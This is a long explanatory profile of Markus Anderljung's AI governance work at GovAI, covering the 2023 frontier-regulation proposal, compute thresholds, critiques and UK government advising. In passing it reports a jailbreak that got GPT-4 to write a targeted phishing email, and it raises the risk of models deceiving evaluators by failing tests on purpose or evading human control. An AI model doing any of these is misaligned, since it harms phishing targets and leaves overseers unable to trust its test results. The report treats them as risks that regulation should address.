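# Markus Anderljung's AI policy work and government advising at the Centre for the Governance of AI

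## Anderljung's roles at GovAI and how the organisation advises governments

Markus Anderljung is a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. He was first author on a 2023 paper that made an early, detailed case for regulating the most capable AI models. He has also worked in the UK Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. He was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

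Most of this work concerns "frontier" AI. In the 2023 paper, a frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The model behind a leading chatbot might qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, because it isn't general-purpose. Governments have since written their own definitions, which differ from the paper's.

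### GovAI's history, structure and money

In its 2021 post about leaving Oxford, GovAI dated its founding to 2018, the year it became a centre within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, counts from 2016 in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), including an earlier research group at Yale that was followed by an Oxford programme in 2017.

GovAI left Oxford and became an independent non-profit because Allan Dafoe, its founder and director at the time, was offered a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. GovAI had already been considering the change, partly because a non-profit would have far less administrative overhead and partly because most of its members worked outside Oxford.

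GovAI relied for three more years on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a project's legal and financial affairs. When it relaunched, GovAI thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary" sponsorship. It separated from its sponsor at the time, Effective Ventures, in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Since then, an American charity has controlled a British subsidiary. Anderljung sat on the subsidiary's three-person board at the start of 2026.

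GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting visiting positions. By November 2026 its *Team* page listed about 60 people, not counting affiliates and directors. Its spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to central London, partly to be nearer to policymakers.

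Most of GovAI's known funding comes from philanthropic foundations. In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and expected a new commitment from it to cover most expenses for two years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, donated again in 2025, along with Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GovAI's last two annual reports list donors without amounts, so it is hard to tell how far its dependence on one funder has fallen. At the start of 2025, GovAI was still planning to hire a fundraiser to reduce that dependence.

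A commenter on the 2021 post raised possible conflicts of interest, asking how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies with a DeepMind employee as co-leader. GovAI answered that staff with a clear conflict would recuse themselves and that no one sector (industry, policy or academia) would hold a majority on the board. The same commenter later welcomed GovAI's statement that it took no money from private companies, and urged a permanent ban, arguing that even the hope of a future grant could bias the work. Dafoe ended up as president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel took over running the organisation. Dafoe left the board in 2024, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Looser ties remain, as four of the affiliates on the November 2026 team page, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind.

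### Anderljung's posts from 2020 to 2026

Online biographies of Anderljung disagree, mostly because few of their hosts update them, so dated documents are a better guide. His contributor page on Lawfare, an American law and security site, lists him as head of policy at an "Oxford-based" organisation, and both details are now wrong. GovAI's own profile describes him as "currently serving" as an EU vice-chair, but its report on 2025 refers to that job in the past tense.

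In September 2020, Anderljung introduced himself as a project manager in *AMA*, an open question-and-answer thread. He divided his time between recruitment, research management, policy engagement and operations. He probably became deputy director next. Later biographies mention that role without dates, but it must have ended by 5 January 2022, when GovAI posted its report on 2021, which listed him as head of policy. In the report, Garfinkel credited Anderljung and two colleagues for their work in getting the organisation through its exit from Oxford.

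He was then seconded (temporarily posted) to the Cabinet Office in 2022, so he was head of policy both before and after the secondment. The short biography in GovAI's 2024 report omits the earlier period, going directly from deputy director to the Cabinet Office.

He still held the title in March 2023, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made him an adjunct fellow (CNAS, 2023). The May 2024 staff list gives his title as head of policy and senior research fellow. Later that year GovAI made him director of policy and research, which put him in charge of research beyond his own team. He still held that title at the start of 2026.

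By November 2026 Anderljung's title had changed again. The GovAI team page lists him as principal researcher and John Halstead as director of research. Halstead joined as a research scholar and later led GovAI's work on threat modelling (working out how someone might use AI to do serious harm). Anderljung's new title suggests that he does more research and less management, though the team page doesn't show how the two men divide the work.

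### The 2022 Policy Team

In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, published on 1 August 2022, Anderljung wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years" to prepare for advanced AI. GovAI had itself contributed to this shortage. In its replies to comments on the Oxford post, it had described most of its research to date as "fairly foundational" and said that it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

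The intended readers were the companies building the models and the governments of the US, the UK and the EU, but not China. Anderljung did not argue for this choice, but the leading Western developers were mostly American, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the UK was working out its own approach.

He planned to place a few bets at a time, and GovAI published the opening three with the questions behind them:

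- Compute governance. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. The team would ask whether it offers a good point of control, for example for spotting high-risk systems and putting them under scrutiny.
- Corporate governance. How can a company's board oversee its managers, and what can AI developers learn about managing risk from other industries?
- Regulation. Should the law target foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt to many uses? What should it require of them?

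Compute attracted policy researchers because governments can detect chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers, and because very few firms make the advanced ones. None of this holds for data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. A 2024 paper that Anderljung co-wrote later set out this reasoning.

Anderljung also listed ways to get from a question to a recommendation. One was to start from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and work backwards to what someone would have to do now. Another was to prepare for a particular event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. The team might also test existing recommendations, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, or advise on an ongoing project like the US National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared research infrastructure.

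The team deliberately made advocacy a secondary activity. It would spend some time on it but expected "to lean heavily on other actors for that". The only reason given in the announcement is the shortage of good recommendations. The list of bets supports this, because the team was still asking whether foundation models should be a regulatory target and so had nothing to campaign for yet. The drawback is that the advocates also choose which recommendations to push and how to weaken them, and anyone who later tries to trace a law back to GovAI's research has to do so through those intermediaries.

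On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in AI governance post, an undergraduate asked whether there were openings for people at the very start of a career. Anderljung replied under the GovAI post that the organisation had used undergraduates as research assistants but would probably do better with people who already knew AI governance or had experience in another field.

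A reader pointed out that the UK was leaving AI to its existing regulators, which specialise in finance, data protection, competition and online content. The reader asked whether GovAI would respond to government consultations and how it could keep up with so many subjects. Anderljung replied that it had already responded to three official requests for advice since May, two American and one British. He conceded that the team would struggle to cover all those areas and said it would build up knowledge and contacts where that looked promising. The team had only three members: Jonas Schuett, who worked on corporate governance; Lennart Heim, who worked on compute; and Anderljung, who led the team from the San Francisco Bay Area.

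Working with policymakers soon took up much of the team's effort. GovAI's *Policy Team Project Manager*, a job advertisement from Anderljung's time as head of policy, lists policy engagement first among the duties. GovAI replaced the Policy Team with looser workstreams in 2024 but kept the team's priorities. Its core research areas that year were compute governance, risk management at AI companies and frontier regulation.

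### Routes from research to policy

Research gets from an organisation like GovAI to an official's desk in several ways, and some are much easier to check afterwards than others.

Papers are the fullest record of an adviser's work. They have a date and named authors, they give an adviser room to set out an argument and its weaknesses, and anyone can look up who cited them. But the 2023 paper on frontier regulation has 24 authors, and the author list does not show which ideas were Anderljung's. A citation is also weak evidence of influence. If an expert witness cites a paper before a Senate committee, the witness found it useful, but the senators may have ignored it. Opinion articles reach people who don't read the papers. In 2023, Anderljung and Paul Scharre wrote one for *Foreign Affairs* on how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

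Responses to official calls for advice are almost as easy to check. American agencies issue requests for information, and the British equivalents are consultations and calls for evidence. These let an adviser answer the agency's own questions before it makes a decision. If the response is public, a reader can compare it with what the agency did, although other respondents may well have asked for the same thing. GovAI listed seven items of policy advice from January 2023 to March 2024, three of which name Anderljung and colleagues as authors.

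Much less is known about GovAI's private memos. GovAI wrote that it had produced "a number of memos" for UK policymakers in 2023, and none of them is among those seven items. An adviser can use a memo to answer one official's question in time for a meeting, and can write more bluntly than in a paper. The evidence that these memos exist is a sentence in an annual report that also asks its readers for donations, and their contents remain unknown.

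The public likewise learns little about meetings beyond their topic and date. Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington in 2023, and in October 2024 GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on the UK's planned AI legislation. Some of GovAI's events run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

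GovAI has seconded staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to the AI Security Institute (the government body that evaluates risks from advanced models) and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. A seconded adviser works inside the host organisation, sees its deadlines and politics directly, and may see a policy while it is still a draft. However, the adviser's work then belongs to the host, and ministers put their names to the result. The record usually gives only the adviser's job title and a rough date.

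A formal drafting role, such as Anderljung's on the EU code, brings an adviser closest to the wording of a rule. The final text and the list of people in charge are both public. But drafting is collective, and a finished code seldom shows who wrote a given clause or who talked the others out of a stricter one.

GovAI also advises companies directly, mainly on their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, several leading developers promised to write one. GovAI gave feedback to some of them, though it hasn't named them. In *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, an interview from his time as head of policy, Anderljung said that the way to get such companies to listen is to look for a problem they already have or will soon start to feel.

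Some of GovAI's former staff and fellows go on to work in government. Its three-month fellowship took 12 researchers in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024, and former fellows have gone to the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and several British government bodies. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This may turn out to be GovAI's most effective route into government, though it is also the one for which Anderljung can claim the least personal credit, since Valerie Belu has run the fellowships since 2024.

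## The proposal to regulate frontier AI models

Most AI rules that governments were considering in early 2023 dealt with particular uses, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the most capable models also needed their own rules, starting during development.

Anderljung and his co-authors defined a frontier model by what it might be able to do, because they wanted some duties to apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They did not think any model released by then had reached this level. The definition excludes narrow systems, even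 dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxins, because their developers can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can deal with it.

A regulator would need something easier to measure than whether a model could be dangerous. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested training compute and gave 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) as an example of a threshold, perhaps more than any model had used yet. A company can estimate its compute use before it starts training, and one that can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. The paper conceded that it had no definition precise enough for a law. Some of its authors would have preferred to cover any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, so that the regulator would not have to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the rules apply.

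### Why the rules would start before release

Three problems led the authors to regulate development as well as use.

"Frontier AI Regulation" calls one regulatory challenge the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly, although researchers dispute how often this really happens. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Anderljung gave arithmetic as an example: a model answers almost at random until, at some scale, it seems to learn how to do the sum. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they took a while to notice that language models do better on many tasks when told to reason step by step.

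The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find ways around its safeguards, and the same request can be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. Anderljung described how a colleague got GPT-4 to write an email that would trick a particular politician into clicking a link. The colleague only had to tell the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher.

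Capabilities also spread, which the authors called the "proliferation problem". Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Thieves might also steal a model before its developer releases it.

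Together, the three problems are worse than any one alone. If a developer overlooks a dangerous capability in a model and the model then spreads, nobody can recall it.

### Standards, visibility and licences

The proposal had three parts. First, developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Second, regulators would learn about the companies' work through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections. The third part was a way to make companies comply.

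Anderljung and his co-authors described increasingly strict ways to ensure that companies comply with safety standards. Companies could voluntarily certify themselves, though the co-authors expected this to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could demand information, publicly name offenders and fine them. The government could also require a licence, which would let it stop a dangerous release instead of punishing the company afterwards. Drug makers already need approval before they sell a new medicine. Licences for development are rarer, but American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them.

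*Frontier AI Regulation* reserves licences for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that requiring them for the models of 2023 could create excessive burdens. Anderljung was keener on licensing. He told 80,000 Hours that his "favourite regime" would license the developer, each release and probably each training run, but that his co-authors were less sure. He said he would introduce such a regime at once if he could. If it were guaranteed to happen either then or a year later, though, he might choose to wait, because rules written too early could fix bad standards in place.

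### One model from training to withdrawal

Suppose a company expects to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a general-purpose research assistant. In the strictest version of the scheme, the company tells the regulator about the training run and applies for a development licence. It has to show that it can protect the model from theft and that it keeps a register of safety incidents. It also trains small versions to predict the full model's capabilities. The standards might forbid the run if it would use far more compute than was used to train the largest model known to be safe.

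The company tests saved copies during the months of training. Afterwards, its staff and outside experts try to get the finished model to do dangerous things, and check how reliably it does what its developer intends. The result determines how the company may release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* sketches four levels:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
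| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise scientific literature but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for a year, and limits on who gets the weights |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but can also predict pathogens that evade them | Release with strong safeguards |
| Severe risks that the developer can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

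The testers put this assistant on the third level. The company gets a deployment licence on condition that it checks who its customers are, prohibits some uses and restricts fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). The company then repeats a lighter version of the assessment about every three months.

A year later, users connect the assistant to laboratory software, which turns out to let it get a dangerous pathogen made with little human help. The assistant moves to the fourth level and the company withdraws it, which works only because the weights never left the company's servers.

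Testing is the least reliable part of the proposal. Anderljung compared it to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers try to prove a claim false. If skilled people repeatedly fail to make a model do something, the model may be incapable of it, but they have not proved that. A deceptive model might fail on purpose. He thought developers would need better ways to study what goes on inside a model, and said evaluating controllability looked harder than evaluating dangerous capabilities.

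### The 2023 expert survey

Anderljung and his co-authors backed several of their proposed standards with a survey that GovAI had run that spring. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which has Anderljung among its seven authors, reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited, a rate of 55.4%. Respondents rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks).

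On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people use a model, and hiring outsiders to attack it. The July proposal includes all of these in some form.

The survey shows much less support for the role of the state. It had no statement about licensing. The closest statements were that labs should register large training runs with a government body and that they should notify one before releasing a powerful model, and both were among the less popular. On a scale from −2 to 2, notification scored 0.9 overall and 0.5 among respondents from the labs, though the gap was not statistically significant. The statement with the most disagreement, at 16.2%, was that labs should not release models much more capable than any existing ones. *Frontier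 AI Regulation* nevertheless includes avoiding large jumps in capability among the standards that frontier models might need.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their sample. They had chosen the experts themselves and probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and few came from fields such as aviation safety or nuclear power. The statements were also abstract, which made them easy to agree with. A respondent could support "appropriate" restrictions without saying which. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven were co-authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out in July. The survey shows a consensus within a small field, so it can't count as independent support for a proposal from that same field.

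### Open models and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on the proposal before its publication and attacked it within days of its release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. But the developer's staff, and anyone who steals the model, would still have the full version. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the proposal's supporters fear, those few people could become more powerful than any state.

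The proposal would disadvantage open models most. Anyone can retrain an open model, so its developer could never offer the same assurance as the developer of an approved commercial model, even if the two models were identical. Howard wanted governments to regulate use instead, because in his view developing a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. They would hold people liable for harm and make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

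Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated parts of this. They called open-sourcing an important public good and wanted to hold back only frontier models, until developers could show that release was safe. They also argued that rules on use would not bind criminals or hostile governments, and that developers use models internally well before release. This is a good answer to the claim that development is harmless. They said less about concentrated power, with only one paragraph near the end proposing powers against abuse of market dominance and public support for access to low-risk systems. Neither measure does much about Howard's worst case, in which the licensed companies are the danger.

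Howard also doubted that anyone could enforce a limit on compute, because volunteers can pool the graphics chips in their home computers and stopping them would take global surveillance. Anderljung proposed a more modest plan. He would begin with the handful of companies already known to train frontier models, and make cloud providers check that their largest customers either have a licence or don't need one. He accepted that secret training would be harder to catch and that falling costs would be a big challenge.

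By June 2026 Howard thought a dangerous imbalance was growing, though no licensing law had caused it. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted, he objected that Anthropic was using its own top model for frontier AI research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. If that is right, it strengthens the worry about unequal access but weakens the case for blaming regulation, because companies can restrict access on their own.

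### Co-authors in the industry

*Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at companies that the scheme would cover: Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI and Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind. The other authors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and several more people with ties to OpenAI. A note on the first page says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. Howard pointed to these connections and warned that licensing could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Established companies can afford the paperwork, and a newcomer would need permission to compete with them.

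The paper lists regulatory capture among the risks. It suggests waiting periods before officials can move to companies they regulated, independent expertise, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. In the interview, Anderljung called concerns about capture "a bit overblown", though real. He argued that every regulated industry carries this risk, so the question is whether the rules would end up so distorted that society would be better off without them. He also suggested giving some powers to existing regulators in each sector and letting people sue developers, since a company can't easily capture all the courts.

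He added that the leaders of some AI companies sincerely want regulation. This is a weak defence, because sincere leaders can still prefer rules that suit their company and may not stay in charge. Anderljung himself expected big technology companies to gain influence over frontier AI, and said companies usually "fight tooth and nail" against regulation until it looks inevitable.

### The limits of compute thresholds

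Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI, also co-authored the 2023 proposal. A year later she published a critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get similar abilities with much less compute.

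Since then, developers have also learned to improve answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this is awkward for regulators because a model below the threshold might match one above it if its user runs it with enough compute. This has limits, since an old model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Counting this compute towards the threshold would make the result depend on how each customer uses the model, which a regulator can't know in advance.

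A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. If these projections hold, a rule meant for a handful of models would cover dozens.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that compute should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describing thresholds as "one tool among many", to be combined with tests of what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats them as a simple but imprecise way to preselect models.

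*Frontier AI Regulation* had already raised some of these difficulties. It suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improve, and noted that someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further. It also said that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against misuse. Hooker's critique is therefore a stronger objection to laws with a fixed threshold than to the original idea of a filter. It is still a serious problem for licensing, because a company needs to know before it starts training whether it needs a licence.

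### Related papers on misuse, rules and adaptation

Anderljung's other papers deal with questions that the 2023 proposal left open. Earlier that year, he and Julian Hazell asked in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* when it makes sense to restrict a capability. They argued for restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be well targeted. Most restrictions also block some good uses, a problem they called the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff".

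A licensing law would still have to specify what a developer must do to get a licence. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compared two ways of writing such requirements. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might name the exact test a company must run. Rules give companies more certainty about how to comply and are cheaper for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting with mostly principles and some rules, watching closely how companies apply the principles, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

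Schuett and colleagues explicitly based this advice on the assumptions that risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They also assumed that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Principles give companies a lot of discretion, so they work only if the regulator can tell a good safety case from a merely well-written one. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted governments to build up expertise urgently. Without it, by their own reasoning, a more rule-heavy approach might be better.

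Another 2024 paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi, Anderljung and others, argues that keeping an AI capability out of circulation becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so society should reduce the harm it does once people have it. Anderljung had described this idea to 80,000 Hours a year earlier, comparing society to a group crossing a minefield with the frontier developers in front. Regulation should make those developers find the mines and mark them for the people behind. But cheaper compute will eventually bring everyone to the same spot, so somebody also has to disarm the mines. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Licensing is then partly a way to gain time, and its value depends on whether anyone uses that time to prepare.

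### What had become law by late 2026

The EU went furthest in making safety standards binding. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the example threshold in the 2023 paper. The Code of Practice that Anderljung helped to draft sets out these requirements in more detail.

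California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make this approach federal law, according to a summary in thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

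None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. China's rules come closer, because providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but they mainly concern the content the chatbots produce. Anderljung's preferred regime, with a licence for the developer and another for each release, has not become law in the US or the EU.

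## Advising the UK government before and after the Bletchley summit

Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist, advising on how the UK should regulate AI, according to 80,000 Hours. It is his only known government post, and he held it when AI was still a minor subject in British politics. His biographies give the job title but not the months he served or any document he worked on.

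Anderljung was still at GovAI in early January 2022. On 5 August, four days after announcing GovAI's Policy Team, he signed a submission to the British government under his GovAI title. Most of the secondment therefore probably fell in the first seven months of the year, though he may have held both jobs for a while.

That would put him in government while officials were preparing the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which went to Parliament in July. Anderljung later co-wrote a history of this period, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). According to this history, the government used the July paper to ask existing regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, coordinate with each other, and prefer guidance to new rules. The paper's main principle was to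 regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself".

A year later Anderljung was arguing in public for rules on the technology too. He may have made the same case inside government and lost, or changed his mind afterwards. He was also some way from the centre of the decision. The Institute for Government's online explainer *Artificial intelligence* says another department leads on AI, and describes the Cabinet Office as one of several with an interest in it, particularly on national security. The secondment is good evidence that he had access to policymakers, but it doesn't show how he used that access.

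The white paper of March 2023 kept the 2022 approach. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles without legal force, and Parliament might strengthen their powers later, when it had time. Ministers considered foundation models separately and decided that specific rules for them would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. This left a gap, because a medical regulator could deal with a faulty diagnostic tool, but nobody had authority over the company that trained the underlying model. Lord Clement-Jones, chair of the House of Lords committee on AI, predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". Anderljung and his co-authors published their own proposal for closing the gap four months after the white paper.

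### The Future of Compute Review

In 2022, an independent panel reviewing the UK's future need for computing power called for evidence. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded for GovAI in *Future of Compute Review*, pointing out that the compute used to train notable AI systems had been doubling every six months and had grown by a factor of 55 million in 12 years. Systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so they can do more good and more harm. A funder could therefore use the amount of compute to judge how careful to be.

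Heim and Anderljung argued that if the UK set up a fund to give academics compute, larger requests should face stricter review. They also argued that the fund should host models on its own servers, so that researchers could use a model without getting a copy and the operator could watch for misuse. As an example, they cited scientists who had used a drug-discovery system to search for poisons. The system generated several new ones, which it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A hosted version could withhold any molecule above a set level of toxicity.

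Much of the submission is more ordinary advice. Heim and Anderljung asked whether academics might benefit more from money, which they could spend on staff, data or chips as they saw fit, than from a central compute scheme. They thought a central scheme might still be better, because a national buyer could negotiate lower prices and some universities are bad at buying computing. They did not answer the panel's question about how the government should encourage the supply of compute.

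The panel's 2023 report recommended a national AI Research Resource for academics. It addressed the security of computing facilities, but covered the risks of AI itself in one short paragraph with no practical recommendations. Anderljung and four co-signatories called this a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin et al., 2023). The complaint was fair, because the call for evidence had explicitly included questions about what risks the spread of compute posed and how to reduce them.

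The five repeated the proposal for stricter review of larger allocations, and asked for academics to have access to leading companies' models. Their other two proposals went much further than GovAI's 2022 submission, because they covered compute that companies pay for themselves. AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot, and might later need a licence for them. Cloud providers would have to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering.

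The licensing idea appears here in a single clause, some months before "Frontier AI Regulation" developed it. One of the signatories, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which would have had to report its own training runs. Whittlestone and colleagues also wrote on their own behalf, whereas the 2022 submission was GovAI's official response.

### From the Taskforce to Bletchley

In spring 2023 ministers still thought of AI mainly as a source of growth. They announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to use AI.

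In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. He also refocused the Taskforce on safety and appointed as its head Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build general AI.

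When Hogarth arrived, the department employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience, he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). The report came out on 7 September, the day the Taskforce took that name. It lists an advisory board drawn largely from AI research and national security, the first researchers to join, and the outside organisations that would help test models. It does not mention GovAI or Anderljung.

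GovAI's known contribution was through the wider Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GovAI wrote memos and lent staff to the department to add "implementation capacity", which suggests that they helped to carry out policy as well as think about it. Garfinkel and Heim published a blog post on what the summit should try to accomplish, and GovAI offered remarks at the summit itself. GovAI's annual report doesn't identify who gave the remarks or which staff did the British work that year, although it names Anderljung for his meetings in Washington. The record therefore doesn't show whether he was involved in the summit.

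The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed inviting China, but his team thought an agreement would mean far less without it. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the US and the EU. The declaration recognised particular risks from frontier AI, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models. An international panel would report regularly on the science, and more summits would follow. The UK turned its Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

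None of this was binding on companies, so the new institute could test their models only if they gave it access. Shortly before the summit, Sunak had complained that only the developers were testing frontier models, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". In the same speech, he said the UK would not "rush to regulate".

GovAI kept working on British policy and on the outcomes of later summits. In January 2024 it held a roundtable on national strategy with the think tank Demos. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger 2024) compiled the background reading. That May the UK co-chaired the Seoul summit, and in November GovAI and the AI Safety Institute ran a conference in California on designing and implementing the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The conference was more substantial than remarks at a summit, because the companies' promise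 was vague and someone had to work out what would count as keeping it.

### Colleagues in government and the donors behind them

Some of Anderljung's co-authors went to work for the UK government. Jade Leung co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" while at OpenAI and later joined the AI Security Institute. In August 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, and she split her time between the two jobs, according to MLex's *Jade Leung appointed as UK prime minister's AI adviser* (2025). She replaced Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley. Divya Siddarth, another co-author, joined the Taskforce on secondment from a non-profit in 2023.

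Anderljung encouraged this kind of move. He told 80,000 Hours that governments often lack expertise on AI, so even a young person who understands the technology can have a big impact there. But careers like Leung's are poor evidence of his influence. She was one of the paper's lead authors and may have held her views before working on it.

One objection to this circle's closeness to government concerns its funding. Donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. If the same donors fund many of the experts ministers listen to, ministers may focus on hypothetical disasters and neglect existing harms, such as algorithmic discrimination. GovAI is open to this objection because its largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

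Concern about catastrophic risk extended well beyond those donors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, signed the May statement, and the Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People like Anderljung also didn't get what they most wanted. He said in 2023 that his main request to governments was proper regulation of frontier models, and Sunak's government didn't introduce any. This is a decent answer to the charge that donors controlled policy, but a weaker one to the charge that they skewed it, because a small group with common funding can affect which problems ministers think about without deciding what they do.

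### The regulator proposed in 2025

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a book chapter released as a preprint in July 2025, is Anderljung's fullest statement on British policy. He shares first authorship with Oliver Ritchie, a GovAI colleague.

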